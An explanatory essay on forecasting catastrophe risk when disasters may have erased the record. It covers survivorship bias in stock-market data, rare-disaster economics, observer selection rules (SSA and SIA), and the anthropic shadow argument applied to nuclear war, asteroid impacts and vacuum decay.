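# Forecasting trends when a catastrophe could have erased the record

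## How a catastrophe can be missing from the data

Most forecasts estimate a rate or trend from past observations, such as floods on a river or the yearly output of solar panels, and extend it into the future. This method is hard to apply to catastrophes because a severe enough one destroys archives and kills people, and the observations that would have warned of it can be lost too. A forecaster who relies on the surviving record may then think the world is safer than it is.

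The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. That was the first use of nuclear weapons in war and, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 event *Nuclear History*, it remains the last. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the chance that somebody uses one in war next year. Zero events in 81 years gives an estimate of zero, which hardly anyone believes. In *Observer selection effects*, lecture notes written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg points out that the absence of war does not mean that war has no probability. Counting 1945 gives one nuclear war in 82 years, or about 1.2% a year. But in 1945 only one country had the bomb and its enemy could not retaliate with one, whereas nine countries have it now, so it is doubtful that 1945 belongs in the same series.

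That leaves a column of 81 zeros. How much the zeros are worth depends on why they are there.

### Three reasons for an empty record

The simplest explanation is that the event is rare and the record is short. If the chance of nuclear use were one in a thousand each year, the probability of 81 years without it would be about 92%. In this case nothing has been erased from the record, but it is too short, and more years or similar cases would help.

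Another possibility is that disasters removed some of the cases while others survived. Sandberg tells the story of Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised on armour for aircraft in the Second World War. Inspectors had counted the bullet holes on planes that came home. Wald recommended putting the armour where those planes had no holes, since planes hit in those places had not come home. He avoided survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that survived as typical of all the cases that started. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a financial example in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The best long-run data on shares come from the American and British stock exchanges, where shares have done very well. Wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out entire exchanges in other countries, so those countries have no continuous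 records to compare.

Lost cases can at least be recovered in principle, because somebody was outside the disaster. Airfield staff know how many planes took off, including those that never returned. Bostrom quotes a story from Francis Bacon about a man in a temple who is shown a picture of people who made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. The man asks where the people who drowned after their vows are painted. Bostrom comments that nobody could see the bottom of the sea, but people on shore could have noticed that the sailors were missing, so ordinary care with statistics is enough to deal with the missing cases.

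The last possibility is that the disaster would have removed everyone able to keep the record. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered events that would destroy the whole Earth, such as an accident that creates a microscopic black hole. They warned that the Earth's long survival does not show such events to be rare, because observers only ever find themselves in places that escaped. Collecting more data of the same sort does not help. Bostrom's primer illustrates this with the evolution of intelligent life. If we could ask every intelligent species whether intelligent life evolved on its planet, all of them would answer yes, and we would still have no idea how often it happens, because the planets where it failed have nobody to reply.

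Which of these explanations fits the nuclear record depends on what the forecaster means by nuclear war. If an army fired a single warhead on a battlefield, the world would know within hours, so the 81-year record is complete for that event, though short. Most larger wars would also leave people alive to record them. *Resource* (2026), from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), estimates that a war using 3% of the roughly 12,187 warheads held by nine states could kill up to one person in three. IPPNW campaigns for abolition and has no reason to choose a low figure, but even at that toll two people in three would survive. Only a far worse war, one that ended the species or came close, could be missing from the record because nobody was left. The 81 years without a nuclear war therefore pose different problems for forecasting nuclear use and for forecasting human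 extinction.

### The hazard rate

To estimate next year's risk from a record, forecasters usually use the hazard rate, *r*, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of going *t* years without the event is exp(−*rt*).

The formula comes from repeated multiplication. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, through two years 0.99 × 0.99, and through 81 years 0.99^81, or about 0.443. Dividing each year into ever smaller slices, with the risk spread evenly over them, changes the answer to exp(−0.81), or about 0.445. For small rates the difference is negligible.

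Even with a 1% yearly chance of nuclear use, an 81-year period without it would occur 44% of the time. When the yearly chance is tiny, the chance of at least one event still grows large over a long enough period. The Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) makes this point in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* about a yearly chance of one in a thousand. By the formula, that rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one event in a century and 63% in a thousand years.

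Assuming a constant rate is convenient, but it is doubtful for nuclear war. Bunn lists reasons to think that the hazard has changed: the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and China has more than tripled its force. When the rate varies, the forecaster adds up the yearly rates and puts the total in place of *rt*. Suppose the hazard was 1.5% a year for the first 40 years and 0.5% for the next 41. The total is 0.805, and the chance of no nuclear war in that time is about 45%. If the order is reversed, so that the hazard triples, the total is the same. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war therefore cannot distinguish the two histories, although next year's chance is three times higher in the second. Judging whether the risk is rising requires other evidence.

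### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The hazard formula gives the chance of a quiet record for a given rate. Forecasters need to infer the rate from the quiet record, which they can do with Bayes' rule. The prior is how strongly one believes each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The posterior is the belief after seeing the evidence, and is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

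Suppose a forecaster thinks two hypotheses are equally probable, a safe world with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and a dangerous one with 1%. The likelihood of 81 quiet years is 0.92 in the safe world and 0.44 in the dangerous one. Multiplying each by the prior of one half gives 0.46 and 0.22. The forecaster divides both by their sum, 0.68, so that the probabilities add up to one, and gets 68% for the safe world and 32% for the dangerous one. Next year's chance of a catastrophe is the average of the two hazard rates weighted by these probabilities, about 0.39%, down from 0.55% before the evidence.

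So 81 years without nuclear use are fairly weak evidence of safety, and the answer still depends heavily on the two rates the forecaster chose to consider. A real estimate has to allow for every rate from zero to some large value, and choosing a prior over those rates is a separate problem.

The likelihoods of 0.92 and 0.44 also assume that someone would have been there to see the record if it had come out otherwise. If the event were instead a war that kills everyone, anyone who looked back would find a quiet past, whatever the hazard rate was. If the evidence is really "a quiet past, as seen by someone who exists to look", then both likelihoods are 1, the posterior is the same as the prior, and next year's chance stays at 0.55%. Milan Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) concludes that survivors tend to underestimate the true risk, a claim now known as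 the anthropic shadow. The claim is still disputed, and whether it is correct depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, for which philosophers have two main rules.

### Observers as part of the evidence

An observation selection effect is a filter on evidence that arises because someone must exist to observe it. Fishing nets and telephone polls also filter evidence, but a better net or poll fixes that problem, whereas no better tool can remove the need for an observer.

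The simpler of the two rules, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your world. Bostrom argues for it in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a later chapter of the same book. He starts with a dungeon of a hundred single-prisoner cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside should be 90% confident that their cell is blue, which most people readily accept. The self-indication assumption (SIA) keeps the random draw but adds that you should also favour worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain.

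The difference appears when the hypotheses disagree about how many people there are. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the world contains 10 people, numbered 1 to 10 (heads), or 100 people, numbered 1 to 100 (tails). You wake up knowing all this, but you do not yet know your number.

Under SSA, your existence doesn't favor either world, since both contain people, so the probability you assign to each stays at one half. Under SIA, the large world gets ten times the weight because it has ten times as many people you might be, so the probability you assign to the small world drops to 1 in 11.

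Now you learn that you are number 7. A random person has a 1 in 10 chance of being number 7 in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large world. Both rules use these likelihoods. If you began by giving the small world a probability of one half, you now give it 10 in 11. If you began at 1 in 11, the likelihoods exactly cancel your earlier preference for the large world, and you now give the small world a probability of one half.

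| What you know | Belief in the 10-person world under SSA | Belief in the 10-person world under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only that you exist | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| You are number 7 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

Bostrom's version, Incubator, has one person in the small world and two in the large one. It shows the same pattern with less extreme numbers. After the person learns which of the possible people they are, the probability of the small world is two thirds under SSA and one half under SIA.

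SIA treats the number of observers in a world as evidence for that world, and SSA does not. The two rules give the same answers when every hypothesis implies the same number of observers, but they can differ when one hypothesis, such as an early catastrophe, changes that number.

SSA also requires you to choose a reference class, the group of observers from which you count yourself as a random draw. Suppose that 90 of the 100 inhabitants of the large world are rocks with numbers painted on them. Rocks are not observers, so Bostrom leaves them out, and each world then has ten candidates, numbered 1 to 10. Learning that you are number 7 no longer favours either world, and SSA gives one half instead of the earlier 10 in 11. If the rocks are replaced with chimpanzees or Neanderthals, which Bostrom lists among the borderline cases, it is unclear which answer is right. Under SIA, the answer after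 learning your number is one half whether or not you count them as observers. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference to conclusions provided the class is large enough for the question, though they support this with intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later work. They also say that SIA used alone pushes people strongly towards whatever theory has the most inhabitants.

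### The forecaster's decisions, in order

Someone who has to forecast a number for next year and then use it goes through roughly these steps. The order matters because an early mistake affects every later step.

1. Say exactly what the event is. One weapon fired in war, a war that kills ten million people, and a war that kills everyone have different hazard rates, and the record is missing different things in each case.
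2. Check the record for lost cases. Did anything start and then drop out of the data, and is there an outside source that would show it?
3. Decide whether one's own survival calls for a correction. For a catastrophe that leaves most people alive the question hardly arises. For one that would leave few or none, the forecaster has to take a view on the anthropic shadow, and perhaps on SSA and SIA.
4. Choose a prior, and turn a record with no events in it into a rate.
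5. Decide what to do with close calls, meaning incidents that could have led to the catastrophe and did not. There are many of these in the nuclear record, while there are no wars. Using them requires an escalation probability, the chance that a given close call would have become the catastrophe, and nobody can observe that directly.
6. Put the hazard into whatever forecast prompted the question. A projection of world population to 2100 either assumes that no nuclear war interrupts it or includes the chance that one does, and its readers need to know which.
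7. Settle how anyone will score the forecast, given that in the worst outcome nobody will be there to do it.

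## Checking a record for lost cases

Share returns, Bostrom's financial example of survivorship bias, show how a forecaster can look for lost cases. At least 33 of today's countries had a stock exchange by 1900, and economists have argued since the 1990s about how much the later closures should change our view of shares.

The argument grew out of a 1985 calculation by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott. They found that American shares had returned 6.2 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. Economists call this gap the equity premium. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006) recount in *The Worldwide Equity Premium* that standard theory could justify a premium of 1 point at most. One possible explanation for its size is that researchers were studying a country whose market had been unusually successful.

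### Why survivors look better than they were

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) found in *Survival* that when a researcher can include only the assets that lasted, measured return appears to rise with risk even when the link is spurious. A volatile share is more likely to fail than a steady one, so a volatile share that is still trading at the end probably had good luck. Someone who studies only the survivors will attribute its return to its risk.

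They also found that a surviving market has higher average returns early in the period than late. A market that starts close to collapse stays in the sample only if it moves away from collapse, whereas an established one can survive some bad years. Researchers who look at such a record may wrongly conclude that past returns predict future ones, because the record leaves out the markets that collapsed.

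Longer records normally make an estimate more accurate, but they can make the bias from lost cases worse. *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, a study of investment funds, reports that leaving out funds that closed caused an error of 0.07 of a percentage point a year in one-year samples and 1 point a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Funds tend to disappear after several bad years, so a one-year sample loses few of them.

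### Finding the exchanges that closed

*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) uses share prices from 39 markets, going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, faster than those of any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, a dollar grows to about $23 at the American rate and $1.80 at the median rate.

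To include the failures, they had to decide what shares were worth on an exchange that no longer existed. When a market disappeared for good, they assumed investors lost 75% in the month its prices stopped. When a market closed and later reopened, as in Germany, they measured the fall in prices across the gap and spread it evenly over the missing months.

*A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises an earlier version of their work, which assumed that failed markets lost half their value. A world index of only surviving markets, each counted since its last break, returned 5.35% a year from 1921 to 1995. Adding the failed markets lowered the return to 4.74%. After 75 years, an investor who trusted the survivors' index would expect about 55% more money than the fuller index implies. Markets that closed for good had also fallen by 27%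 in the year before they closed, so prices already reflected part of the disaster.

Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think a 75% loss is too low an estimate. They argue that shareholders in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 lost everything. They also assume a total loss for shareholders in Nazi Germany, Austria after the annexation and France after the armistice, because those regimes could take anyone's property. They accept that the regimes did not dispossess every investor, so their assumption is an upper bound on losses. Part of this disagreement is about whose loss to measure, since an index can recover after a war even if prewar shareholders never get their shares back.

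Another weakness of Jorion and Goetzmann's figures is that they leave out dividends. Dimson and colleagues point out that the pair found pre-1970 dividend data for only four markets besides the American and British ones, and that dividends add roughly as much to returns as the whole equity premium. Dimson and colleagues' own database includes dividends for 17 countries from 1900 to 2005. In it, American shares returned 6.52% a year after inflation, behind Sweden, Australia and South Africa, and the median of the other 16 countries was about 4.65%. The American return is still above the median, but by about 2 points a year instead of 3.5.

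Dimson and colleagues also found that researchers had relied on "easy data", meaning recent, uninterrupted records that skip wars. For 16 countries, the most widely cited earlier source gave returns averaging 3 percentage points a year higher than theirs. One British index for 1919 to 1935 consisted of 30 companies chosen with hindsight from among the largest of 1935. When they corrected this, the premium for those years fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

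Their database has survivorship bias of its own, as they admit, because it covers only 17 countries with complete histories and leaves out Russia and China. Those 17 countries made up about 90% of the world's share value in 1900. If all the shares in the other 10% had become worthless, someone who invested across the whole world in 1900 would have ended up with roughly 90% as much money as someone who invested only in the 17. Over 106 years, that lowers the yearly return by only about 0.1 of a point, from 5.75% to about 5.65%.

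In *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Li and Xu (2002) dispute that survival bias seriously inflates the American premium, and simple arithmetic supports them. For total collapses to explain 3 percentage points of yearly return, about 3% of exchanges would have to collapse each year, and only about 2% of those open in 1900 would have lasted until 2025. But in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) have continuous histories for 21 countries. If 33 exchanges existed in 1900 and the other 12 all failed, the failure rate was about 0.4% a year. Even that may be too high, since some countries could be missing only because their records are poor.

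The same yearbook puts the American return at 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, and found that shares beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries. That result necessarily leaves out any country where a revolution wiped out the shareholders.

Lost cases may not change the average return much, but they have a far larger effect on the chance of a bad outcome, which matters to someone forecasting catastrophes. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, assembled about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and closed exchanges. They resampled this record many times to simulate 30-year investments. The chance of losing money after inflation was 12.1%, against 1.2% using American data alone. Japanese shares lost 21% after inflation in the 30 years from the end of 1989. Based on the American data alone,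 the probability of a result that bad is 0.5%.

### The peso problem

A record can also be misleading when no cases are missing from it. Suppose investors believe there is a small chance of an economic collapse every year. They will pay less for shares, and the lower price means a higher return in each year without a collapse. A researcher who studies a calm period will find investors earning high returns for taking a risk that doesn't appear in the data. Economists call this the peso problem because investors priced in a fall of the Mexican peso well before the government devalued it in 1976.

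In 1988 Thomas Rietz proposed that fear of rare disasters, such as another Great Depression, could explain the equity premium. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) thinks few economists accepted this because the theory seemed to need disasters more frequent and more severe than the real ones. The American record could not settle the question, because it contained only the Depression. Barro therefore searched the twentieth-century records of 35 countries for falls of at least 15% in output per person, counting a fall that lasted several years as one event. He found 60 in 3,500 country-years, or 1.7% a year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%.

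| Fall in output per person | Events | Chance per country per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% or more | 60 | 1.7% |
| 30% or more | 24 | 0.7% |
| 45% or more | 10 | 0.3% |

When Barro added these disasters to a standard model of share prices, the predicted premium rose from 0.16 percentage points to 3.6, or 5.4 after allowing for company debt. The actual premium is about 7. The result depends on how averse to risk people are assumed to be, and a slightly lower value cuts the 5.4 to 2.4. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, which uses later data for up to 40 countries, also matches the average premium with a level of risk aversion it considers reasonable.

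Barro also calculated that a sample without disasters would overstate the premium by only 0.4 percentage points and economic growth by 0.5, so again the averages are not far off. But the danger of a disaster still has a large effect on prices, because people mind a 50% loss much more than they enjoy a slightly better ordinary year.

The list of disasters also has gaps. To be included, a country outside the rich group needed nearly continuous data from before the First World War, and several have no figures for the years around the Second, such as 1942 to 1948 in Indonesia and 1941 to 1945 in Malaysia. Among countries with shorter records, Barro mentions a 75% fall in Iraq between 1987 and 1991, which exceeds the 64% maximum in his main sample. That maximum covers only countries whose statistics lasted, so a forecaster should expect the true range to extend further.

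Even if prices reflect disasters that have not happened, interest rates are a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war. Mehra and Prescott, objecting to Rietz, argued that the danger must have been greater before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than after it, so real interest rates should have risen afterwards as people stopped rushing into safe government debt, but they did not. Barro replied that government debt is not safe in a nuclear war, since the government would probably default. Fear of a disaster lowers interest rates and fear of default raises them, so the overall effect could go either way.

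### Working through a record

The financial work suggests a procedure that a forecaster can use for other kinds of record. The numbers in this example are invented.

The first step is to list all the cases that existed at the beginning, using a source written at the time, because a list made today will tend to leave out the failures. For example, a 1950 trade directory might name 20 stock exchanges.

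The next step is to find out what happened to each one. Suppose 15 were still trading in 2000, and the other five had closed for good after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years.

Pooling the cases then means adding up the years in which each exchange could have closed. The 15 survivors contribute 750 years and the other five contribute 100, for a total of 850. Multiplying 20 exchanges by 50 years would give 1,000, which is too high because an exchange that has already closed can't close again.

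The last step is to estimate the rate again. Five closures in 850 years gives a hazard rate of 0.59% a year, or about a 25% chance that an exchange closes within 50 years. The surviving records alone would show no closures in 750 years.

The return changes much less. If shares on the 15 surviving exchanges earned 5% a year for 50 years, a dollar invested on each became about $11.47. If the closures wiped out the dollars on the other five, the average over all 20 is $8.60, a return of 4.4% a year.

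Sometimes nobody can trace a case. Suppose the directory also lists a twenty-first exchange whose fate is unknown. If it survived, the rate is 0.56%, and if it closed soon after 1950, the rate is 0.71%. Reporting that range is better than leaving the exchange out, because paperwork is more likely to be missing when something went wrong.

Pooling also assumes that the cases are similar enough to share a rate. A forecaster interested in stable countries may want to exclude the others, but must use only what people knew at the time. Dropping a country because it later collapsed would bring back survivorship bias. Anarkulova and colleagues therefore classified countries as developed using economic measures that would plausibly have been available at the time.

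### When there is only one case

Pooling cases adds the most information when a disaster can hit one case and spare the others. Of Barro's 60 events, 47 happened during the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War, so they are not fully independent. He notes that one could instead count three global shocks in a century, a rate of 3% a year for the world as a whole. The 3,500 country-years therefore provide much less evidence for forecasting global disasters than their number suggests.

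There is even less data to pool for nuclear war. Counting each of the nine nuclear-armed states separately would add years of observation but no wars, and those years would not be independent, because a war between two of the states could draw in others. Conventional wars provide many more cases, but their sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large wars account for most of the deaths.

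An actuary who wants to know how unusual a group of centenarians is can look up what happened to everyone else born in the same years. There is no similar check for a war that killed everyone, because humanity has only one history and it has not ended.

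## The argument that survivors underestimate risk

Some astronomers think that planets with complex life are rare, and cite Earth's catastrophes as a reason. Its asteroid strikes and eruptions were mild enough to spare life as a whole but severe enough to clear away old species and make room for new ones, which looks like extraordinary luck. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković replied that people should expect to find that their planet's past was survivable, because a planet with a much worse past would have no observers. He also argued that if our past had to be survivable, it is a poor guide to the dangers of the next million years.

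### A thousand planets

Ćirković's toy model has a single possible catastrophe, which happens with probability *P* over some stretch of past time. If it happens, the species survives with probability *Q*. He had in mind an eruption like that of the Indonesian volcano Toba about 74,000 years ago, and he chose *P* = 0.5 per million years and *Q* = 0.1.

Suppose 1,000 planets each go through a million years under these odds. The volcano never erupts on 500 of them, and all 500 end the period with geologists. It erupts on the other 500, and the species survives on only 50 of those. Geologists therefore exist on 550 planets and find an eruption in the rocks on 50 of them, or about 9%, although the chance of an eruption was 50%.

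In general, a fraction 1 − *P* of planets escape the catastrophe and a fraction *PQ* suffer it and survive. Among planets with survivors, the fraction with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*),

which is never more than *P*. Ćirković divided *P* by this fraction to get an overconfidence factor, the number of times by which the true chance exceeds what survivors find:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

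With his numbers this is 0.55 / 0.1, or 5.5.

The argument is strong because none of the geologists has made a mistake. They could all date every layer of ash correctly and still find too few eruptions. Even if geologists on all 550 surviving planets pooled their records, as someone studying stock exchanges would, they would still get 1 in 11, because there are no records from the 450 dead planets. The volcanoes have not changed, so each surviving planet still has a 50% chance of an eruption in the next million years.

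The size of the factor depends on both probabilities:

| Chance of catastrophe, *P* | *Q* = 0.9 | *Q* = 0.5 | *Q* = 0.1 | *Q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 1.99 | 9.9 | 99.0 |

For rare catastrophes the factor is close to 1/*Q*, its upper limit, so it depends almost entirely on how deadly the event is, which is hard to know. Ćirković's value of 0.1 looks too low for Toba itself, though he called his numbers "quite conservative". Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most species of great ape show no collapse in numbers at the time. If *Q* was 0.9 instead, the factor falls from 5.5 to 1.06.

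As *Q* goes to zero, the factor grows without limit. If nobody can survive an event, anyone able to check the record will find no such event in it, whether *P* is 1% or 99%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

Ćirković and colleagues' main example is vacuum decay, a speculative event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at close to the speed of light. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators would not set it off. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, in collisions more energetic than any accelerator's, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that we could not have found anything else, and they raise the same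 objection to a 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. They accept Hut and Rees's other point, that nature produces far more of these collisions than any accelerator could.

If one nuclear war in a thousand would end the species, a figure Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for illustration, then the model's *Q* is 0.999 and the factor is at most 1.001. That is small enough to ignore when forecasting nuclear use. For a war that kills everyone, *Q* is zero, and on this argument the 81 years without nuclear use are no evidence of how likely such a war is.

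### Repeated disasters and the recent past

The 2010 paper extends the model to *N* occasions on which a disaster could strike. On each occasion a disaster happens with probability α, and each disaster kills everyone with probability β, so β does the job of 1 − *Q*. The probability that a species goes through exactly *k* disasters and survives them all is

C(*N*, *k*) × α^*k* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *k*) × (1 − β)^*k*,

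where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* disasters among *N* occasions. Adding this up over every possible *k* gives the chance of surviving at all, which simplifies to (1 − αβ)^*N*.

With the toy model's values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, only about 9% of species survive four occasions. The average history contains two disasters across all species, but only 0.36 among the survivors.

The disasters a species has survived are evidence about β. If the record contains two, the formula includes (1 − β)², which is 0.81 when β is 0.1 and 0.01 when β is 0.9, so the evidence favours the milder value by 81 to 1. If the record contains none, β drops out and the survivors learn nothing about how deadly a disaster would be. For example, forecasters cannot learn from 81 years without a nuclear war how many people one would kill.

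The timing of a catastrophe matters too, because life needs time to recover. Ćirković and colleagues illustrate this by borrowing a half-joking speculation that some dinosaurs could have evolved intelligence. The asteroid that struck 65 million years ago would have killed those observers and probably left the planet unable to produce others two million years later, but it did not prevent humans from evolving much later. Early research on mass extinctions suggests that recovery takes tens of millions of years.

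The worst disaster that observers can find in their past can be enormous if it happened long ago, but must be smaller if it happened recently. Ćirković and colleagues draw this limit as a line on a chart of severity against time, sloping down towards today, and call the region above it the anthropic shadow. Ćirković (2008), in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, writes that nobody can hope to find traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, though one could still hit us in the future. A forecaster who plotted such a record would see the worst disasters becoming milder and might mistake that for a real trend.

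### What the craters show

Ćirković and colleagues looked for this slope in a database of the Earth's impact craters. They plotted crater size against age and found no large, recent craters except for one clear outlier, Chicxulub, which formed 65 million years ago. They suggested that the chart might illustrate the shadow.

The empty corner is weak evidence, because chance would often produce one too. If Chicxulub-sized impacts happened every 100 million years on average, the chance of going 65 million years without another would be exp(−0.65), or 52%. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a reader replotted the database and saw only a faint sign of the effect. The same reader's earlier charts had used a logarithmic time scale, and another reader pointed out that such a scale makes large craters seem to thin out towards the present even if they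 arrive at random.

The Moon offers a better test because the same population of asteroids hits it, and impacts there would not have prevented us from existing. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought that dating a large set of lunar craters was beyond the methods of the time. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, have since dated 111 of them, each at least 10 kilometres across. Big impacts throw out boulders that stay warm through the lunar night and crumble over about a billion years, so an orbiting heat sensor can tell young craters from old ones.

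Mazrouei and colleagues found no relation between a lunar crater's size and its age, and found that the Earth's 38 known craters of 20 kilometres or more have nearly the same mix of sizes as the Moon's. If the anthropic shadow had removed many large impacts from the Earth's record, the Earth should have proportionally fewer large craters than the Moon. They also concluded that impacts became 2.6 times more frequent about 290 million years ago. A later study of craters on Mars, *Has the impact flux of small and large asteroids varied through time*, disputes this and favours a steady rate, but that disagreement does not affect the comparison of sizes.

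The Moon's craters show that, for asteroids, the anthropic shadow has little effect on most of the record. They do not refute it, because it would hide only the very largest impacts, and neither the Earth nor the Moon has had enough of those in the last billion years to test whether it exists.

### Which hazards the argument covers

Ćirković and colleagues set three conditions for the bias to matter. The hazard must have been able to destroy our species or its ancestors, its frequency must be quite uncertain, and estimates of that frequency must come mainly from evidence on Earth. Their examples are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and very strong solar flares.

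These hazards do not all meet the last condition equally well. Astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, and they can look for dangerous asteroids through telescopes instead of relying on old craters. Evidence from outside the Earth can remove the problem entirely. For example, nobody could estimate the chance that a black hole will hit the planet tomorrow from the Earth's history alone, but astronomers can estimate it from what they know lies near the Sun. Supervolcanoes are the hardest case because their history is recorded in the Earth's own rocks.

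The paper lists nuclear war among the threats to human existence but concentrates on natural hazards, because the distant past provides little evidence about weapons that did not exist then.

### Estimating risk from a late planet

In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival. For events that turn planets into black holes or exotic matter, they looked at other planets. If any planet from Mercury to Neptune had collapsed this way in the past 4.6 billion years, astronomers would still notice its gravity. Observations of planets around other stars, and of stars more than 10 billion years old, tighten the limit on how often such events happen.

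Vacuum decay can't be tested by looking for other planets it has destroyed, because its bubble would reach us at the same moment as the light from their destruction. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If vacuum decay strikes a given region of space on average once every τ years, the region survives for a time *t* with probability exp(−*t*/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers will live on planets that formed early. When τ is one billion years, for example, a region is about 150 times as likely to last until 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang as until 9.1 billion.

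Tegmark and Bostrom started from a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date *t*. They multiplied it by exp(−*t*/τ) and rescaled the result, which gave the formation dates observers should expect for each value of τ. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the survival chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

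| Confidence level | Average time between catastrophes is at least |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years |

The first row means that if τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would find that their planet formed as late as ours or later. Shorter values of τ would make our position even more unusual. At the strictest level, the chance of such a catastrophe is at most about one in a billion per year. Tegmark and Bostrom then cited a report estimating that dangerous collisions occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as in accelerators, and put the yearly risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion.

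The physicist Adrian Kent quickly found a flaw. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent 2005) explains that the method works only if a catastrophe can ruin a region before its planet exists. An asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If planets are equally vulnerable whenever they form, the Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate of catastrophes. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would prevent later planets from forming.

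Kent's objection to the accelerator figure does not depend on that flaw. On the most cautious assumptions, the cited report showed that nature's collisions were only 10 times as frequent as the accelerator's, which would raise the limit from one in a trillion to one in ten billion. He also doubted that one in a trillion was reassuring when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

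### Estimating risk from 200,000 years of survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly chance that humans go extinct from any natural cause, including causes nobody has thought of, using one fact, that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the likelihood of surviving that long is exp(−200,000μ). They compared this likelihood at each rate with the likelihood at a baseline rate of one in 100 million per year, where survival is almost certain.

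A rate of one in 14,000 per year makes our survival about a million times less probable than the baseline does. At one in 87,000 it is ten times less probable. These are relative likelihoods, not confidence levels, so someone who wants the probability that the rate is below one in 87,000 still needs a prior. Starting the clock earlier gives tighter bounds:

| Starting point | Years survived | Rate with relative likelihood 1/10 | Rate with relative likelihood 1/1,000,000 |
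|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They then asked whether the shadow could have made these bounds too low. Early humans could not date fossils, so nobody could have done this calculation 1,000 years after the species appeared. Perhaps our record is long only because a species takes that long to produce scientists. To test this, they recalculated the likelihoods conditional on humans surviving long enough to become observers, using four models of how long that takes.

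In the simplest model, observers appear through a single chance step that is equally likely in any year. The one-in-87,000 bound then rises to at most about one in 53,000, and the one-in-14,000 bound to at most about one in 12,000, however slow the step tends to be. The bounds change little because, when the extinction rate is high, most species that become observers do so quickly. If a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and typically needs a million years to produce observers, the few that succeed will do so after about 1,000 years and have a short history. Our history is 200,000 years long, so a high rate still fits it badly.

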